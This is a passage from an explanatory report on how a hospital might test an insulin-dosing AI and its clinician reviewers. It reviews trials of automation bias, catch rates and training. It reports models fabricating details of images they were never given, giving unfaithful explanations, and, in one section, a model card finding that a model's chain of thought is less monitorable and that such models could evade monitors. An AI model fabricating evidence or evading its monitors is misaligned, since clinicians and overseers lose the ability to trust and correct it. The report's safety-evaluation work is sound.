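Reading the rationale is no substitute for these tests. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models questions about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, and most models did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in such evaluations. When repeatedly asked to diagnose non-existent scans, heart traces and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

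The descriptions looked no different from those the models wrote about real images. The small text-only model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, although it had never received an X-ray. A radiologist who judged a system by how convincing its explanations were could not have told that they weren't based on an image.

Gu and colleagues found similar problems when they checked models' explanations by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, and when a model misread an image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of most models on two of the question sets. The researchers give examples of unfaithful explanations but no rate, so their audit doesn't show how common the problem is.

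Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, and a hospital might hope to use it as a record of the model's real reasons. Relying on it may be getting harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought could support monitoring. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

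That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says the model was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly, and these experts fear that other companies will extend the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

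None of this concerns insulin doses, and a model that can evade a monitor when told to may still give a nurse honest reasons. But a hospital that tested one version's rationales can't assume the next version's are as faithful, so it would have to repeat the tests after each change of model.

### A rule for the insulin function

A hospital could require the four tests below before a recommendation with the highest risk grade is released. The limits are a proposal, and a hospital might reasonably choose others.

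| Test | What the assessor does | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change | Changes the ward, bed, staff names and record number together in 29,956 records | Any dose moves by more than one unit |
| Relevant change | Lowers the glucose readings, worsens the kidney tests or records that the patient has stopped eating, one at a time | Any dose rises |
| Missing evidence | Deletes all recent glucose readings without warning | The function still recommends a dose |
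| Conflicting patients | Asks specialists to review 299 patients whose ward and readings point to different doses | Any dose is seriously wrong |

Each record should come from a different patient. If the function uses a language model whose output varies, the assessor should first run unedited records several times. If the dose changes by more than one unit between runs of the same unedited record, that is reason enough to block release.

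The maker may object that the ward matters medically, for example because its patients receive sugar through a drip. The maker should then add the drip as an input to the function and repeat the test. If the drip was the real reason, the dose will no longer depend on the ward's name, and the function will also work for patients on other wards who receive a drip.

Heat maps and written rationales should be usable as evidence against the function but never in its favour, even when they point to the glucose readings. If an explanation points to an irrelevant feature, the maker has to run a feature-change test on that feature. The maker of an opaque function should also train a readable one on the same data and report how the two compare. If they perform about equally well, the hospital should use the readable one.

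Specialists would need about 75 hours for the 299 conflicting patients, plus the time to find them. The other three tests need a few days of preparation and then mostly computer time, so the hospital could apply them to the tablet renewal as well. A flu reminder hardly needs them, since a nurse can check its basis in the patient's record. The maker could rerun these three tests in an afternoon on each monthly update of the insulin function, long before a hospital could finish a new outcome check. If a retrained version had started using the patient's ward to recommend doses, the hospital would know before any nurse gave a dose it recommended.

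## Training clinicians and relying on their review

A nurse or doctor usually makes the final decision about the diabetic woman's 24 units, even if the insulin function passes every test of its doses and its reasons. Much of the regulation described earlier relies on that person. US law leaves some software outside device rules because a professional can independently review its recommendations, and COCIR wants a lower risk class for software that professionals oversee. A hospital that grades the function as high-risk may also require everyone who uses it to take a course on AI. How much this protects patients depends on how many wrong recommendations trained staff stop, which researchers have begun to measure.

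### What a course can and cannot change

A good course can teach a nurse that the maker tested the function only on adults who eat normal meals, so she questions a dose for a patient on tube feeding. It can also show her examples of past errors and teach her to open the glucose chart before she accepts a dose. This training makes her more likely to stop a visibly wrong dose, such as 240 units, or an increase for a patient whose last reading was low.

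The course trains the nurse but does not change the function. If the function made one serious error in 1,000 doses before the course, it will still make one in 1,000 afterwards, and nobody will have learned which features it relies on. An attendance list is a procedural check and contains no evidence about the doses.

Shortcuts show the limit of clinician review most clearly. If the function proposes 24 units because of the woman's ward, but her glucose readings also justify 24 units, a nurse who compares the dose with the chart should approve it. However long the nurse trained, there is no error in the dose for her to notice. She can't catch the shortcut until it produces a wrong dose, and even then she has to open the patient's chart.

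*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most of the projects it covered gave users little or no formal training. One project showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video.

### Oversight and literacy under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, so a single nurse may confirm an AI's insulin recommendation.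 The Act's high-risk duties, including these, will not apply before December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices.

Since February 2025, the AI literacy duty in Article 4 has required organisations that make or use AI of any risk grade to take measures, as far as they can, to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed that it and the member states should instead encourage organisations to train people. Neither version requires a hospital to find out whether its staff catch wrong recommendations, and a list of who attended training could satisfy either.

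Knowing the rules may make people more likely to follow them. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a survey of nurses at one Romanian hospital. Those who knew more about AI law were much more likely to use a warning system as the hospital's procedures required. Nurses trained in AI governance also followed procedure more often, but that link weakened once the researchers accounted for legal knowledge. The study measured whether nurses followed the procedure, but a nurse can follow it and still approve a wrong dose.

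### Forty-four trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested how much wrong AI advice misleads physicians trained to use AI. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they chose, consult recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-4o.

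The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the chatbot's recommendations without added errors. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

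Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. A participating physician could therefore name the right disease and still lose points for ordering the wrong test.

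| Result | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the average score in the other three must have fallen by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If the wrong advice affected only those participants, it lowered their average score in the three flawed cases by about 40 points.

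The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show how much the training helped, because every participant received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14 that the trained physicians lost. The trial was also small, used written cases instead of patients, and gave one group far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

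Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial can't rule this out, since no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An earlier experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) supports them. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as an AI's. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse whether or not it was labelled as an AI's.

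The reply that clinicians would also believe a colleague's wrong advice is a good objection to the idea that machines have a special influence over doctors, but it doesn't make review a better safeguard. A hospital that relies on a nurse to catch wrong insulin doses needs her to resist wrong advice, and it doesn't help the patient that she would have believed a colleague too.

### Does training help?

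The same research group interprets one of its trials as support for training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians, all with AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% per case, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, and the physicians with the model took no longer. The paper concludes that physicians critically need AI education. But both groups had taken the training, so the difference measures how much the model helps trained physicians.

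A comparison with an older trial makes the case for training look stronger. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied physicians who had not taken such a course. Access to a language model raised their scores by only 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. The gain was 25 points larger in the trial with training, but the two trials took place in different countries and at different times, and any of the differences between them could account for part of the gap.

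Results for medical students are less encouraging. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds without knowing whether the change was an improvement. All the students were given the lecture, so this study can't measure its effect either.

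The most direct evidence in favour of training comes from outside medicine. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the program's advice, though they still didn't check everything. For the insulin function, this suggests a course in which nurses review some wrong doses as well as being told that they occur.

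Years of practice also help clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
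|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would see little reason to prefer an experienced reader. But even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestions were wrong.

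A hospital could fairly easily test whether its own course works. If it has 40 nurses to train, it can randomly assign 20 to take the course this month and the other 20 to take it next month. After the first group finishes and before the second starts, all 40 would review the same set of sound and wrong doses. The difference in how many wrong doses the two groups catch would be an estimate of the course's effect, and every nurse would still get the training.

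### Physicians who saw the AI proved wrong

In principle, clinicians could discover that a model is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether they do in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In two online experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

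The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

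| Experiment and measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so withholding it meant six or seven fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, the average physician would have seen about eight of 11 treated "less sensitive" patients recover, and 13 of 19 untreated ones. Although these rates are nearly equal, the physicians rated the drug as moderately effective for that group.

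Some of this mistake has little to do with AI, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. But the labels caused the 20-point gap between the two groups in the second experiment. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or liked AI more in general, were not measurably more influenced by the labels. This casts doubt on training meant to protect patients by making staff more sceptical of AI.

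Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. The researchers also recruited them through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession honestly. Doctors in practice know the diseases they treat and can consult charts, histories and colleagues. But deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they saw.

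### Explanations shown to the reviewer

Showing clinicians a model's reasons did little to offset the harm from biased predictions in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which used deliberately biased image models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine points with them. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points.

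Physicians did better in a newer study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its diagnoses in plain language. For laypeople, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate as before, even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

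Xu suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible for a rash, which the physician can examine directly. Expertise would help less with an insulin dose that depends on a dozen readings. Xu's suggestion also assumes that the explanation shows what the model used, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

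Reviewers may also fail to look at explanations when they most need them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians who reviewed AI recommendations for patients with sepsis. When a recommendation was unsafe, the physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often, but not noticeably more at the explanations on it. They also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often to work out what was wrong.

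### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

A hospital can also change when the reviewer sees the AI's advice. The physicians in Xu's study deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first, and most when it came with a written explanation. If they had to form their own view first, they had something to compare the recommendation with.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't seem to stop clinicians from accepting good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Across 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. The clinician's first answer differed from the AI's in only 13 of those 46, so misleading advice accounted for a small part of the harm. When clinicians and the AI disagreed,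 the clinicians accepted its answer 79% of the time.

Whether clinicians see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less for average accuracy than for catching errors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Scores averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with conventional resources. Workflows with similar averages can still differ in safety, because deferring to the AI helps whenever it is right, and in most such studies it usually is.

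The AI also has to give its answer without seeing the clinician's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, in 21 settings, on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the models were given an expert clinician's reasoning, they shared at least three possible diagnoses with that clinician in 93.5% of runs, compared with 65.8% without it, even though the researchers had told them to do their own analysis.

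When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia" into a chatbot and gets the same diagnosis back, that agreement is weaker evidence than she may think. In terms of the formula for two checks, showing the clinician or the model the other's answer makes their misses more correlated.

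For insulin, the doctor could enter her own dose in a field that the function can't read before seeing its recommendation. If she enters 20 units and the function proposes 24, the difference gives her a reason to open the chart. At three minutes a dose, this would take two and a half hours a day for 50 doses, or 15 minutes for only the five with the largest changes.

### Warnings and confidence signals

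After their trial of planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

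*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes how the researchers planned to set the light. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the physician would see a red light.

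Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from a change that requires no extra staff, though the interval includes very small gains. The score covers all six cases together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from physicians rejecting wrong advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the reminder about accuracy from that of the lights, since the same physicians saw both.

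The lights encourage caution and also give the physician information about the specific case, so they act as a second check, carried out by other models. That check may have been easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors deliberately and GPT-5.1 could spot errors it would not have made itself. A model is less likely to detect its own mistakes, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same ones. If all three models rated a wrong insulin dose as sound, it would get a green light, and the nurse would have more reason to trust it than without the light.

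### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A hospital can measure the value of its human review by planting known errors among real recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Festor and colleagues ran the published test closest to the insulin case. In a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse, 38 physicians each chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for six patients. After each choice, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI and had to decide whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

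The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's summary is 92%, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, which worked on only two physicians, both junior.

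This result is much better than those in the trials of diagnosis, likely for several reasons. The unsafe doses were extreme, so Festor and colleagues warn that the 83% may be too high. The physicians had also chosen their own dose first, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. A tired nurse looking at 24 units instead of 20 at 10 p.m. has none of these advantages.

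If e is the share of recommendations that are seriously wrong and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, the share that still reaches patients is:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose the outcome test has shown that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the function's doses are seriously wrong, and the hospital wants no more than 1 in 10,000 doses to be seriously wrong when they reach patients. Its reviewers then have to catch at least 90% of the seriously wrong doses. If they catch 83%, up to 1.7 in 10,000 could get through. The hospital should use the lower end of the confidence interval for the catch rate. If that is 75%, up to 2.5 in 10,000 could get through.

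To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 90% of errors, a test needs 29 planted errors if they catch all of them, or 46 if they miss one. This is far less work than testing the function alone, which would take 29,956 cases to show the same final rate. Each of the two tests can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the result will be worthless. The table gives three wrong insulin doses and invented catch rates for each.

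| Planted dose | What the reviewer needs to catch it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 240 units instead of 24 | The number on the screen | 100% |
| 24 units for a patient with low readings | The glucose chart | 80% |
| 24 units for a patient who has stopped eating | A nursing note or a visit to the bedside | 30% |

If the hospital plants equal numbers of each kind of error, its reviewers will catch 70% overall. But if 80% of the function's real errors are of the last kind and the rest are split evenly among the other kinds, reviewers will catch only 42% of all real errors. The hospital should therefore report a rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how often each kind occurs. If it doesn't know how often they occur, it should use the lowest rate.

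The errors should also be rare and come without notice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI seldom makes mistakes, and so miss the few that occur. Reviewers who know that half the doses in a training session are wrong will catch more errors than they would in routine work. Planting one error a day among 50 real doses would take 46 days to produce 46 errors. Even that is 20 times the function's real error rate, so the reviewers may still be more alert than usual. A pharmacist who knows about each planted dose must be ready to block it before anyone injects it.

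The hospital also has to count the sound doses that reviewers wrongly stop. If reviewers rejected 29% of sound insulin doses, as the physicians did in the simulation, they would stop 14 or 15 of the 50 doses each day, while a seriously wrong dose would appear only about every three weeks. Some patients whose doses were stopped would get their insulin late or at a worse dose. In the study of ear images, when clinicians rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time.

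In three trials, AI alone scored higher than clinicians who used it, which might lead some researchers to conclude that human review does more harm than good. In the nephrology trial, clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 90%, higher than either group that used it. In the trial of 58 AI-trained physicians, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

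These results are a serious argument against letting reviewers override an AI on instinct, but a weaker one for removing reviewers, because a written case contains everything the model needs, while a real patient's record may leave out something a nurse can see at the bedside. The hospital could ask reviewers to give a reason each time they stop a dose, and have a specialist judge a sample of those reasons.

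If the reviewers catch too few errors, the hospital can change the order of advice, add a more independent reviewer or limit the function to patients whose errors the reviewers catch reliably, then test again. Until a test shows a catch rate, the hospital should set c at zero and require the function to meet the full safety target alone. It should also repeat the test after a year of use, in case the nurses have become less careful.
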